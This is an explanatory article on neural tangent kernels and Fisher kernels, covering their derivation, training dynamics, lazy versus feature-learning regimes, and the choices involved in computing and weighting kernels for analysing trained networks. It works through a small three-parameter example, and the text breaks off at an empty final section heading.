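# Neural tangent kernels and Fisher kernels as tools for analysing trained networks

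## Gradients, kernels and Fisher information: the background

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures the similarity between two inputs to a neural network. Two inputs are similar if small changes to the network's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, would change its outputs on both in the same way. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the NTK in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to study how very wide networks train. The Fisher kernel is an older, related measure from statistics, which Jaakkola and Haussler (1998) proposed in *Exploiting generative models in discriminative classifiers* as a way to compare objects such as DNA and protein sequences. More recently, interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute internally, have calculated such kernels on trained networks and split them into components, hoping that the largest components correspond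 to things the network learned to detect.

The mathematics behind this is mostly linear algebra plus one differential equation.

### The Jacobian and the kernel

Let f(x; w) be the output of a network on input x, where w is the list of the network's p parameters. For now, the output is a single number. The dataset has N inputs x₁, …, x_N with target values, or labels, y₁, …, y_N. The vector f contains the network's N outputs on these inputs, and the vector y contains the labels.

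The gradient of f(xᵢ; w) with respect to w is a list of p derivatives, one for each parameter. Stacking the N gradients as rows gives the Jacobian J, an N × p matrix. If the parameters change by a small amount δw, the N outputs change by approximately J δw.

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that assigns a number to a pair of inputs and that can be written as an inner product φ(x)·φ(x′), where φ turns each input into a list of numbers, and the inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Computing K for all pairs in a dataset gives an N × N kernel matrix. Different choices of φ give different notions of similarity. The NTK is what one gets by choosing the parameter gradient as φ:

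K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w) · ∇f(x′; w), or for the whole dataset, K = JJᵀ.

For example, the network f(x) = abx has two parameters, a and b. Its gradient with respect to these parameters is (bx, ax), so its kernel is K(x, x′) = (a² + b²)xx′. Because the kernel depends on a and b, it generally changes during training. The kernel computed from the gradients of a particular finite network is called the empirical NTK (eNTK). It is called the initial kernel at the random starting parameters and the trained kernel at the end of training.

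Kernels matter in machine learning because one can make predictions from them directly. In kernel regression the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, α₁K(x, x₁) + … + α_N K(x, x_N), with the weights chosen so that the predictions match the labels on the training inputs. If the kernel matrix is invertible, the weights are α = K⁻¹y, and the prediction is

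f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

where k(x) is the vector of similarities between x and the N training inputs. There is no network in this formula. All the knowledge about which inputs resemble which sits in K, and someone has to supply it.

### What gradient descent does to the outputs

The link between the NTK and training takes three lines to derive. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets it out with the Jacobian, as follows. Take the squared error L = ½‖f − y‖² on the training set, and idealise gradient descent as a continuous flow, which is what it becomes as the step size goes to zero. The parameters then move against the gradient of the loss:

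dw/dt = −Jᵀ(f − y).

The outputs move because the parameters do, at the rate df/dt = J dw/dt. Substituting gives

df/dt = −JJᵀ(f − y) = −K(f − y).

The parameters now appear only through K. The entry K(xᵢ, xⱼ) measures how strongly an error on xⱼ pushes the output on xᵢ. Training on one example therefore also shifts the network's outputs on every example with a similar gradient.

If K is the eNTK at a given instant, the equation holds at that instant for any network trained this way, even if K changes during training. With a different loss, the gradient of that loss with respect to the outputs replaces f − y. Optimisers such as Adam, which most large models use in some form, rescale each parameter's step separately, which puts an extra matrix in the middle of the product JJᵀ. The plain eNTK of a model trained with Adam therefore differs slightly from the matrix that governed its training.

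Now suppose that K does stay fixed. The equation is then linear, and the eigenvectors of K solve it. Because K is symmetric and has the form JJᵀ, it has N mutually perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_N of unit length, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N that are never negative and satisfy Kvⱼ = λⱼvⱼ. Each vⱼ is a list of N numbers, one per input, so it gives every input in the dataset a score. An eigenvector together with its eigenvalue is an eigenmode. Let cⱼ = vⱼᵀ(f − y) be the part of the error that lies along mode j. Multiplying the flow equation by vⱼᵀ gives dcⱼ/dt = −λⱼcⱼ, and therefore

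cⱼ(t) = cⱼ(0) exp(−λⱼt).

The error along each mode shrinks independently at a rate set by its eigenvalue, so the error along a mode with eigenvalue zero never shrinks. For example, if K = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] for two inputs, the modes are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1. By time t = 1, the error common to both inputs has fallen to 5% of its starting value, while the error in the difference between them has fallen only to 37%. The network therefore learns what the inputs share faster than it learns to tell them apart.

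Real kernels have far more uneven eigenvalues. Jacot and colleagues approximated the infinite-width kernel with a network 10,000 units wide and found that its three largest eigenvalues on 512 handwritten digits from MNIST were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The error would therefore shrink about forty times as fast along the top mode as along the next one. But the top mode was almost constant, giving nearly the same score to every digit. The next two spread the digits out, and they judged these much more interesting. A large eigenvalue marks a direction in which the outputs change easily, but that direction may not distinguish the inputs in any way a person would care about.

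Running the fixed-kernel flow to the end gives a closed formula for the trained function. The output on a new input x obeys df(x)/dt = −k(x)ᵀ(f − y), the error on the training set decays as exp(−Kt), and the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity is K⁻¹. So

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀),

where f₀(x) is the output on x before training and f₀ without an argument is the vector of starting outputs on the training inputs. If the network starts with outputs of zero, this is exactly the kernel regression formula given above. Expanded in modes, it reads f∞(x) = Σⱼ (vⱼᵀy / λⱼ)(k(x)ᵀvⱼ), so each mode contributes according to how strongly the labels vary along it. The factor k(x)ᵀvⱼ is useful in its own right. It extends a mode's scores from the original dataset to any new input, as Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, points out.

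### The infinite-width theorem

The previous derivation assumed a fixed kernel, and Jacot and colleagues proved that this assumption holds in a particular limit. They considered a fully connected network of fixed depth, whose weights start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with a factor of 1/√n in front of the weights leaving a layer of n units. They proved two results as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another.

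At initialisation, the kernel converges to a deterministic limit. For a finite network the initial kernel depends on the random draw of the weights, but this randomness averages out as the width grows. What is left depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting parameters, and one can compute it layer by layer without building a network:

Θₗ₊₁(x, x′) = Θₗ(x, x′) · Σ̇ₗ₊₁(x, x′) + Σₗ₊₁(x, x′).

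Here Σ is the covariance between the random network's outputs on the two inputs, and Σ̇ is the average product of the nonlinearity's slopes for those inputs. The added term Σₗ₊₁ comes from training the last layer, and the product term comes from training the layers below it.

The kernel stays at that limit during training. This result requires a twice-differentiable nonlinearity with a bounded second derivative, and a condition on the total size of the training signal, which holds for squared error. Under these assumptions the closed formula describes the network, apart from the random starting function f₀. Jacot and colleagues also showed that, for inputs of equal length and a non-polynomial nonlinearity, the limiting kernel is positive definite if the network has a hidden layer. Its eigenvalues on any finite set of distinct inputs are therefore all positive, so the network eventually fits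 any labels.

To see how finite networks approach the infinite-width limit, Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks for 200 steps and compared the kernel before and after. At width 500 the kernel had visibly grown, or "inflated" in their word, while at width 10,000 it had hardly changed. The kernel of the toy network f(x) = abx grows in the same way, because increasing the product ab from a small start raises a² + b². They also trained networks on a target that differed from the starting function by half of the second MNIST mode, so that in theory the network should move to it in a straight line. Networks of width 1,000 and 10,000 stayed closer to the line than networks of width 100. The narrow networks also converged faster, which they tentatively attributed to the inflation, since multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate.

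Why would width freeze the kernel? The kernel changes only if the gradients change, and the gradients change only if the parameters move far enough for the network's curvature to matter. With more parameters, each needs to move less to produce the same total change in output. If every parameter stays close to its starting value w₀, the network is well described by its first-order Taylor approximation,

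f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀),

which is the linearised network. It can still be a complicated function of x. But it is linear in w, so its gradients, and its kernel, never change.

Width turns out to be only one route to this behaviour. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that the cause is a choice of scale, and that almost any smooth model will train like its linearisation if one multiplies its output by a large enough constant and arranges for the output to start near zero. They compared how much one gradient step changes the loss with how much it changes the Jacobian. For squared error, the Jacobian barely moves while the loss falls if

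‖f(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(w₀)‖ / ‖Df(w₀)‖² ≪ 1,

where Df is the first derivative with respect to the parameters and D²f the second. In words, the distance the outputs still have to travel, times the curvature, must be small compared with the squared slope. Multiplying the model by a constant α multiplies the slope and the curvature by α, so the ratio falls as 1/α provided the starting outputs stay bounded. The same analysis explains why width alone does not settle the matter. A two-layer network of m units whose output carries a factor of 1/√m becomes lazy as m grows. Their condition gives no such guarantee when the factor is 1/m, and the network then converges to a different limit, in which its units keep moving.

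### Lazy training and feature learning

Chizat and colleagues called this behaviour lazy training. In the lazy regime the kernel stays nearly fixed while the loss falls, whereas in the feature-learning regime it changes substantially. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) defines feature learning as the regime in which the kernel changes on the same timescale as the loss.

The contrast matters for interpretability because a fixed kernel cannot learn new features from the task. In most of this literature, a feature is a property of the input that some internal part of the network has come to detect, such as a curve in an image or a verb in a sentence. The limiting NTK depends on the architecture and the inputs but not on the training labels, as the derivation in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) shows. If the same photographs were relabelled by camera model instead of by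 subject, the limiting kernel and its eigenmodes would stay the same. The labels only determine how much weight each eigenmode gets in the final prediction.

The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* explains the intuition using single units. (GP stands for Gaussian process, the random function that an untrained network becomes at infinite width.) The network's output is the sum of contributions from n units, so each contribution has to change by only about 1/n for the output to change by a finite amount. As n grows, the network learns the task while each unit still computes roughly what it did at random initialisation, so a unit that detects cars after training would have had to detect them before training.

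In the comments, a reader objected that features might be combinations of many neurons rather than single neurons, and that some combinations do move by a finite amount even in the limit. The post's author agreed, but replied that the tangent kernel governs all later learning and does not change. Whatever the network carries over to a new task would then help only where a property relates to the output in the same way in both tasks. The exchange ended without full agreement, but the formal results favour the author. According to *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), the matrix of similarities between hidden representations does not evolve in this limit, and fine-tuning a pretrained network is no different from fine-tuning a randomly initialised one. People build most useful language models by pretraining and then fine-tuning them, so the limit leaves out something central about them.

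Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, called the lack of feature learning a "fatal weakness" of the NTK as a model of real networks. They showed that it results from how the weights and learning rates scale with width, and that the standard scaling also prevents feature learning in the infinite-width limit. Their alternative, the maximal update parametrisation, has an infinite-width limit in which features change.

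In experiments, lazy training has also reduced accuracy. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks to imitate a target network with three neurons. At a small initial scale, training recovered the three neurons' directions. At a large scale, the weights hardly moved, and the network fitted the training data just as well but generalised worse in 100 dimensions. The convolutional image networks they tested also lost accuracy as they became lazy, until they were no better than some classical linear methods.

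Where the infinite-width theorem holds, the trained kernel equals the initial kernel, so its modes contain nothing learned in training. Analysing a trained kernel is therefore useful only if the kernel changed during training, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

### Fisher information and the Fisher kernel

The Fisher kernel starts from a probability model instead of a network with a numerical output. Let P(x | θ) be the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to an example x. The gradient of its logarithm, Uₓ = ∇ log P(x | θ), is the Fisher score. It records, parameter by parameter, how one would adjust the model to make x more likely. The Fisher information matrix is the average outer product of the score with itself,

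F = E[UₓUₓᵀ],

where the average runs over examples that the model itself generates. F has one row and one column for each parameter, and it measures how strongly the model's distribution responds to small parameter changes. If θ shifts by a small δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and the new distribution, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is approximately ½δᵀFδ. A direction in which F is large changes the model's behaviour a lot for a small step.

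The Fisher kernel combines the two:

K_F(x, x′) = Uₓᵀ F⁻¹ Uₓ′.

The inverse of F corrects for differences in gradient size that arise merely from the units in which the model is written. As a result, the kernel does not change under any smooth, invertible change of parameters. The kernel also treats two examples that share something rare under the model as far more alike than two that share something common. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability θ, the score for heads is 1/θ, the score for tails is −1/(1 − θ), and F = 1/(θ(1 − θ)). The kernel is then (1 − θ)/θ between two heads, θ/(1 − θ) between two tails, and −1 between a head and a tail. With θ = 0.01, two heads have similarity 99 and two tails about 0.01.

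Jaakkola and Haussler wanted to use generative models of biological sequences in classifiers. Biologists had good models of this kind, in particular hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as the output of a chain of unobserved states and can handle sequences of any length. The best classifiers of the time, such as support vector machines, needed a similarity measure between examples, and nobody had a systematic way to define one for sequences of different lengths. The Fisher score turns each sequence into a gradient vector of the same size, whatever its length, so the classifier can use a similarity measure derived from the generative model.

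They tested the idea on two problems. The first was recognising boundaries between coding and non-coding DNA among 9,350 fragments from the worm *C. elegans*, each 25 letters long. They deliberately chose the worst model available, which gives every sequence the same probability. Its gradients still record which letter is in which position, and a classifier using a quadratic version of the resulting kernel beat two better generative models used on their own. The second problem was recognising distant relatives among proteins, where the kernel classifier substantially outperformed the hidden Markov model it was derived from. Because that model had several thousand parameters, they left F out of the protein experiment and used the plain inner product of the scores. They considered the information matrix "less significant" than the scores and argued that with enough data the matrix no longer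 matters.

Without F, the Fisher kernel is an inner product of gradients, like the NTK. The Fisher kernel uses gradients of a log-probability, while the NTK uses gradients of the network's raw output. Gordo, Gaidon and Perronnin (2015), in *Deep Fishing*, applied the Fisher kernel idea from 1998 to trained image classifiers three years before the NTK was named. An ordinary classifier is not a generative model of images, so they used the gradient of its classification loss, computed as if all classes were equally likely. They found that for a single fully connected layer, the similarity between two gradients is the similarity of the activations entering the layer times the similarity of the error signals propagated back to it. Two images therefore get a high score only if both their activations and their error signals are similar.

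F and K are closely related under squared error, which corresponds to treating the network's output f(x) as the mean of a normal distribution with variance one. The score for an observed value y is then (y − f(x))∇f(x), and averaging its outer product over y gives ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ. Summed over the dataset, this gives the Fisher matrix F = JᵀJ, while the kernel is K = JJᵀ. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and if v is an eigenvector of K with a non-zero eigenvalue, then Jᵀv is an eigenvector of F with the same eigenvalue. So each of these eigenvectors of K, a set of values over inputs, corresponds to a direction in parameter space. For classifiers and language models, the Fisher matrix has weights between the two Jacobians that depend on the predicted probabilities, and the match is exact only if the kernel includes the same weights.

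### The empirical NTK hypothesis

What would justify reading the trained kernel of an ordinary finite network? The flow equation still holds when the kernel moves, and one can still integrate it. For a network that starts with outputs of zero, *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) gives the final function as

f(x) = ∫₀^∞ k(x, t)ᵀ exp(−∫₀ᵗ K(s) ds) y dt.

The inner exponential is the share of the error that remains at time t, and k(x, t) is the vector of similarities at that time. If the eigenvectors rotate during training, the exponential stands for a time-ordered product. If the kernel is constant, the integral reduces to k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y. Otherwise every kernel during training contributes, especially those from when the error was still large, and the final function need not be a weighted sum of similarities under the trained kernel.

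Kernel regression with the trained kernel often comes close to a finite network's actual predictions. The empirical NTK hypothesis is the conjecture that this holds in general, or at least in the cases people care about, even where the infinite-width theorem does not apply. This differs from using the infinite-width formula on real networks, because the trained kernel reflects how training changed the gradients. The argument that a fixed kernel learns no features therefore does not count against the hypothesis. No theorem establishes it for realistic networks, and the evidence for it comes from experiments on particular models.

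Lin separates this from a further claim, needed for interpretability, that the top eigenmodes of the trained kernel line up with features the network uses. Part of the motivation is that a feature detector should take an input and return a number, and an eigenmode does that. Lin states that these networks lie outside the lazy regime and that the proposal extrapolates NTK theory well beyond where anyone has derived it.

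Either claim can be true without the other. Regression uses the kernel matrix as a whole, and two modes with equal eigenvalues can be rotated into each other without changing any prediction, so a kernel might reproduce the network perfectly while its individual modes mix several features together. A kernel's top mode can also be close to constant, as it was for the MNIST digits, and reveal very little. Conversely, regression with the trained kernel might miss the network's outputs by a wide margin, because too much of the learning happened under earlier kernels, while the kernel's leading modes still pick out properties that the network learned to detect. One can test the claim about the function by comparing the regression's predictions with the network's on inputs outside the training set. Testing the claim about features requires something to compare the modes with, ideally a network whose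 features are already known by other means.

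## Choosing which kernel to compute

To test either claim on a real network, an analyst must first choose a kernel, because K = JJᵀ does not specify a single matrix when a network has several outputs and several layers. The analyst chooses which output to differentiate, with respect to which parameters, and whether to put a weighting between the two Jacobians. Many people also centre or normalise the result. Two reasonable kernels for the same trained network can rank its modes differently, and one well-known kernel, computed in the most obvious way, gives no ranking at all.

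### A network with three parameters

A very small network is enough to show most of this. Let

f(x) = a(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂),

a linear network with one hidden unit, input weights u₁ and u₂, and output weight a. The dataset has two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets 3 and 4. The outputs are therefore au₁ and au₂. With the columns of the Jacobian in the order a, u₁, u₂,

J = [[u₁, a, 0], [u₂, 0, a]] and K = JJᵀ = a²I + uuᵀ,

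where u is the vector (u₁, u₂) and I is the identity matrix. The direction of u is an eigenvector with eigenvalue a² + ‖u‖², and the direction perpendicular to it has eigenvalue a².

Suppose training starts at a = 0.1 and u = (0.08, −0.06). Then a² and ‖u‖² are both 0.01, so the initial kernel's eigenvalues are 0.02 and 0.01, and its top mode is (0.8, −0.6). This mode is perpendicular to the targets, since 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.

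Under gradient flow on the squared error, da/dt = −u·(f − y) and du/dt = −a(f − y). Therefore a² and ‖u‖² change at the same rate, −2a u·(f − y), and remain equal throughout training. When the network fits the data, au = (3, 4), so a²‖u‖² = 25 and both quantities are 5. The trained kernel has eigenvalues 10 and 5, and its top mode is (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the targets. This is the best case for finding learned structure in the top modes, which makes the example a useful check on the other kernels.

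### Which output to differentiate

A classifier with C classes produces C logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Its kernel has an entry for each pair of inputs and each pair of logits, K_cd(x, x′) = ∇f_c(x)·∇f_d(x′). Finding eigenvectors requires arranging these entries in a square matrix, and Lin uses two arrangements. The per-class kernel keeps only the entries for a single class c, which form an N × N matrix for N inputs. The flattened kernel keeps all the entries in an NC × NC matrix, with a row for each combination of input and class.

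The flattened kernel is the one in the flow equation for a network with several outputs, so it is the natural choice for studying training. But its eigenvectors contain C numbers per input, whereas a feature detector should return one. For a language model, Lin rearranged each eigenvector into a table with one row per input and kept only the strongest component of the table's singular value decomposition, after finding that this component accounted for most of the eigenvector. This may not hold for other models, so an analyst who does the same should check how much the discarded components contain.

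A per-class kernel gives each input one score directly, and its modes describe a single output that the analyst cares about. It omits how an error in one class's logit affects the logits of other classes. The choice of kernel matters in a finite trained network, but not in the infinite-width limit of Jacot and colleagues, where this effect vanishes and the per-class kernels are all the same.

Differentiating only the logit of each input's correct class takes less compute, because it needs one gradient per input, but it builds the labels into the kernel. For example, Lin's formula for the unembedding, the matrix that turns a transformer's last activations into logits, implies that the kernel restricted to that matrix, K_cd(x, x′), is zero whenever c ≠ d. If each input contributes the gradient of its own label's logit, any two inputs with different labels then have similarity zero in this restricted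 kernel, so its modes would separate the classes perfectly even for a network with random weights.

One can also differentiate the log-likelihood of the label y. For a classifier with predicted probabilities q₁, …, q_C, the gradient of this log-likelihood is the sum over classes of (1[c = y] − q_c)∇f_c(x), where 1[c = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Unlike the gradient of the correct-class logit, it includes the competing classes. The cross-entropy loss has the same gradient with the opposite sign, and it gives the same kernel because the signs cancel in the inner product.

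The loss gradient shrinks as the network fits the data. Under squared error, the gradient for input i is rᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is the remaining error, so the loss kernel has entries rᵢrⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ). In the three-parameter network, every entry is zero after training. In a large network that fits most of its data, the few examples it still gets wrong dominate the loss kernel. This helps in finding examples that still have large gradients, perhaps because they are mislabelled, but not in finding what the network learned from the others.

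Two proposals avoid the need for a label. Gordo and colleagues had no label for a test image, so they treated all classes as equally likely. The factor in front of each logit gradient is then, up to sign, q_c − 1/C, which stays well away from zero for a confident prediction. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Representation from Neural Fisher Kernel with Low-Rank Approximation*, instead treated the classifier as a model of its inputs, using the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits as an unnormalised log-probability of x. Its gradient is the average of the logit gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities. This gives one gradient per input and a proper Fisher score, although the classifier was not trained as a model of its inputs.

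### Which parameters to include

An inner product of gradients is a sum over parameters, so the full eNTK is the sum of the layerwise kernels. In the example, the output weight contributes uuᵀ, with eigenvalues 5 and 0 after training, and the input weights contribute a²I, with eigenvalues 5 and 5. Only the output weight's kernel is larger along the target direction. An analyst who computed only the input weights' kernel would find no preferred direction, although those weights moved a long way to fit the targets.

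For a weight matrix inside a larger network, the layerwise kernel has the same product form that Gordo and colleagues found for loss gradients. Lin works it out for transformers, where one factor compares the activations entering the matrix and the other compares the sensitivities of the output to what leaves it. Nothing follows the unembedding matrix, so its kernel for every class is the matrix of inner products between the final activations. The top modes of this kernel are the ones a principal component analysis of those activations would produce without subtracting the mean, so computing gradients there adds nothing to looking at the activations. For the output matrix of the last multilayer perceptron block (MLP, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately), the kernel is again an inner product of activations, multiplied by a constant that depends on the classes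 but not on the inputs. In earlier layers, the sensitivities vary from input to input, and the kernel contains information that the activations entering the layer lack.

The product form also explains why one layer can dominate the kernel. A layer's contribution scales with the squares of its incoming activations and its sensitivities, and ordinary networks don't keep these the same size across layers. Many transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales the activations at each position to a standard size. Lin trained a one-layer transformer without it, and the layerwise spectra differed by orders of magnitude. The full eNTK mostly reflected the layer with the largest contribution, so Lin analysed the layers separately.

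Layerwise kernels also have drawbacks. The more of them one inspects, the more likely it is that some mode of some layer will match a feature by chance. When the layers' kernels are comparable in size, their sum also provides information that the separate kernels do not. In the example, adding the two layers' kernels gives the eigenvalues 10 and 5.

The problem of scale goes deeper than layers, because the eNTK depends on the units in which one writes each parameter. Suppose somebody codes the trained three-parameter network with a new parameter ũ₁ in place of u₁, where u₁ = 2ũ₁. The function is the same, but the derivative with respect to ũ₁ is twice as large, and the kernel becomes

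K = [[21.8, 2.4], [2.4, 8.2]],

with eigenvalues of about 22.2 and 7.8. The top mode is now (0.99, 0.17). It singles out the first input, and the target direction is gone.

Theoretical work on the NTK writes each weight matrix as 1/√n times a parameter of order one, where n is the layer width, whereas most code puts the same factor into the scale of the initial random weights. The network computes the same function either way, but the gradients for the weights differ by a factor of √n and their contribution to the kernel by a factor of n. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) warn about this difference in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* when they compare the NTK with the Fisher matrix. If layers differ in width, the choice of convention also changes how much each layer contributes to the kernel relative to the others.

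For questions about training, the natural scale is the one set by the optimiser. If layer l has learning rate η_l, the matrix in the flow equation is the sum of the layerwise kernels, each multiplied by its η_l. According to *Get rich quick* (2024), layer-specific learning rates and initial variances determine how much feature learning happens, and in linear networks fast feature learning needs layers that start balanced and learn at similar speeds. The three-parameter network started balanced, with a² = ‖u‖². Had it started at a = 10 and u = 0, a² − ‖u‖² would have stayed at 100, and the trained kernel would have had eigenvalues of about 100.5 and 100.2. The target direction would still have had the larger eigenvalue, but only by about a quarter of a percent, so even slight noise could hide it. For questions about what a finished network computes, there is no such natural scale, which is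 one reason for interest in kernels that do not depend on scale.

### The eNTK and the Fisher matrix

JJᵀ and JᵀJ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. If JJᵀv = λv for a unit vector v and λ > 0, then multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives JᵀJ(Jᵀv) = λ(Jᵀv). Jᵀv is non-zero because its squared length is vᵀJJᵀv = λ, so it is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with eigenvalue λ. By the same argument, if a parameter direction g is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with eigenvalue λ > 0, then the list of scores Jg is an eigenvector of JJᵀ with the same eigenvalue.

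For the trained example,

JᵀJ = [[5, 3, 4], [3, 5, 0], [4, 0, 5]],

with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 0. The direction (1, 0.6, 0.8), which increases the output weight together with the input weights, corresponds to the top mode. The direction with eigenvalue zero is (1, −0.6, −0.8). It increases a and shrinks u in proportion, so that their product, and every output, stays the same. There are more parameters than inputs, so JᵀJ must have at least one such direction.

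Under squared error, JᵀJ is the Fisher matrix, up to a factor that depends on convention. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) divides both the kernel and the Fisher matrix by the number of inputs, N. *Fast Adaptation with Linearized Neural Networks* (2021) divides only the Fisher matrix, so the two sets of eigenvalues differ by a factor of N. This doesn't change the ranking of the eigenvalues, but it can make comparisons of published values misleading. According to *TorchNTK* (2022), the Fisher matrix also equals the Hessian of the squared error, the matrix of its second derivatives, when the training error is zero. The top modes of a perfectly fitted regression network are then the directions in which its loss curves most steeply. Both facts also hold for individual layers, with each layerwise kernel corresponding to one diagonal block of the Fisher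 matrix.

*Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks* (Takeuchi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2025) works out this correspondence for a case where the modes can be written as explicit functions. The network has fixed random hidden weights and trains only its output weights, and its inputs are d independent normally distributed numbers. Each eigenvector of the Fisher matrix gives an output function that, after rescaling, is an eigenmode of the kernel with the same eigenvalue. For a very wide network, the top mode is the length of the input, |x|, with an eigenvalue of approximately (2d + 1)/4π. The next modes are the d individual coordinates, each with eigenvalue 1/4, followed by products of pairs of coordinates divided by |x|, with eigenvalue close to 1/(2π(d + 2)). For large d, the remaining modes account for less than 3% of the sum of the eigenvalues.

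### Weighting the outputs of a classifier

For a classifier JᵀJ is no longer the Fisher matrix. The gradient of the log-probability of class c with respect to the logits is e_c − q, where e_c is a list of zeros with a 1 in position c and q is the list of predicted probabilities. The Fisher matrix averages the outer product of this vector with itself, with classes drawn from the model's own predictions:

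Q = Σ_c q_c (e_c − q)(e_c − q)ᵀ = diag(q) − qqᵀ.

This C × C matrix is also the Jacobian of the softmax function itself, as *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) sets out. Placing one such block per input along the diagonal of a large matrix, which one can also call Q, gives

F = JᵀQJ, with the matching kernel K_Q = Q^½ JJᵀ Q^½.

The two share their non-zero eigenvalues for the same reason as before, with Q^½J in the role of J.

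There are two good reasons to include Q. First, adding the same constant to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Q removes that direction, whereas the plain flattened kernel can have a leading mode along it. Second, Karakida and colleagues found that in very wide networks with random weights, the largest eigenvalues for a linear output coincide, so individual modes are not well defined, and that the softmax weighting separates these eigenvalues.

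But Q also changes how much each input counts. With two classes, the non-zero eigenvalue of an input's block is 2q(1 − q), where q is the probability of one of the classes. This is 0.5 for an undecided prediction and about 0.02 for one made with 99% confidence, so the undecided input has about 25 times the weight. The modes of K_Q describe where the model's predictions would respond to a small change in its parameters. A property that the model detects with complete certainty will barely register in them, so the plain eNTK on the logits is better for finding such properties.

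### Weighting by the inverse Fisher matrix

The inverse in the Fisher kernel removes the eNTK's dependence on the units of the parameters. Rewriting the parameters through a map with Jacobian T changes each gradient g to Tᵀg and F to TᵀFT, and the factors of T cancel in the kernel. For the same reason, the kernel is the same at two weight settings related by such a rescaling, such as doubling a and halving u.

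For the example one can compute the exact Fisher kernel, with F averaged over the whole distribution of inputs. The network's function depends on its parameters only through the product au. By the chain rule everything about a and u separately drops out, which leaves

K_F(x, x′) = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x′,

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs. This is the same before and after training. The eNTK's top mode turned from (0.8, −0.6) to the target direction, and the exact Fisher kernel did not move at all, because at both times small changes to the parameters can produce any linear function of x. All that the eNTK learned here was in the scale of the parameters, the very thing that the Fisher kernel removes. In a nonlinear network the set of functions within reach does change during training, and so does the Fisher kernel, so the example is an extreme one. Still, it is a reason not to treat independence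 of units as a free improvement.

The estimate of F raises a second problem. Suppose an analyst computes F as an average over the same N inputs on which the kernel is to be evaluated, so that F = JᵀJ/N. In a large network this matrix has rank at most N, far less than its size, so it has no inverse, and the usual substitute inverts only the non-zero eigenvalues. Each parameter direction with eigenvalue λ in JᵀJ has eigenvalue λ/N in F. The kernel multiplies λ by N/λ and gets N:

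every non-zero eigenvalue of K_F equals N.

Summing over the inputs instead of averaging would make every non-zero eigenvalue 1. If the N gradients are linearly independent, as they usually are with many more parameters than inputs, then K_F is N times the identity matrix, and each input is similar only to itself. All the eigenvalues are then equal, so there is no top mode. An eigenvalue routine will still return eigenvectors in some order, but both the eigenvectors and their order are arbitrary.

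The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small constant δ to the diagonal of F before inverting it. The eigenvalue λ then becomes λ/(λ/N + δ), or

Nλ/(λ + Nδ).

The whole kernel equals NK(K + NδI)⁻¹, so we don't need to form a parameter-by-parameter matrix. The results for the trained example, where N = 2, are below.

| Damping δ | Eigenvalue from λ = 10 | Eigenvalue from λ = 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
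| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.96 | 1.92 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.049 | 1.95 |

With δ = 1, the top mode's eigenvalue is only 17% larger than the other's, whereas in the eNTK it is twice as large. As δ grows, the kernel approaches the eNTK divided by δ, so the ratio of the two eigenvalues approaches 2.

The formula always increases with λ, so a damped Fisher kernel estimated on its own inputs has the same eigenvectors as the eNTK, in the same order, but with compressed eigenvalues. Choosing this kernel because it seems better founded therefore amounts to choosing δ. The damping also brings back the dependence on units, because δ adds the same amount for every parameter regardless of its scale. Influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects a prediction, contain a similar inverse, and Lin notes that it suppresses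 the leading directions of the Jacobian.

The inverse Fisher matrix gives a different ranking only if it is estimated on other data. For example, the trained example network might normally receive the input (1, 0) 90% of the time and (0, 1) only 10% of the time. If F is estimated on this larger population, the kernel on the two inputs has eigenvalues 1.1 and 10, and the top mode is the rare input, (0, 1). This ranks properties by how unusual they are compared with the reference data. Such a ranking may be useful, for example when looking for odd behaviour in a narrow set of prompts, but it does not show which properties the network responds to most strongly.

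Most people who compute Fisher kernels on neural networks do not use the full inverse of F. Gordo and colleagues note that the usual approximation to F is the identity matrix, as in Jaakkola and Haussler's protein experiment. Zhang and colleagues keep only the diagonal of F, so that each parameter's gradient is divided by its typical size. This makes the kernel independent of the units of individual parameters, though not of reparameterisations that mix them. In the trained example the three diagonal entries are all 2.5, so the kernel has eigenvalues 4 and 2, and the larger belongs to the target direction. This would hold even with the parameter ũ₁ that ruined the plain eNTK. The diagonal version is a good compromise between the eNTK and the full Fisher kernel, although it leaves out how parameters interact.

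### Centring and normalising

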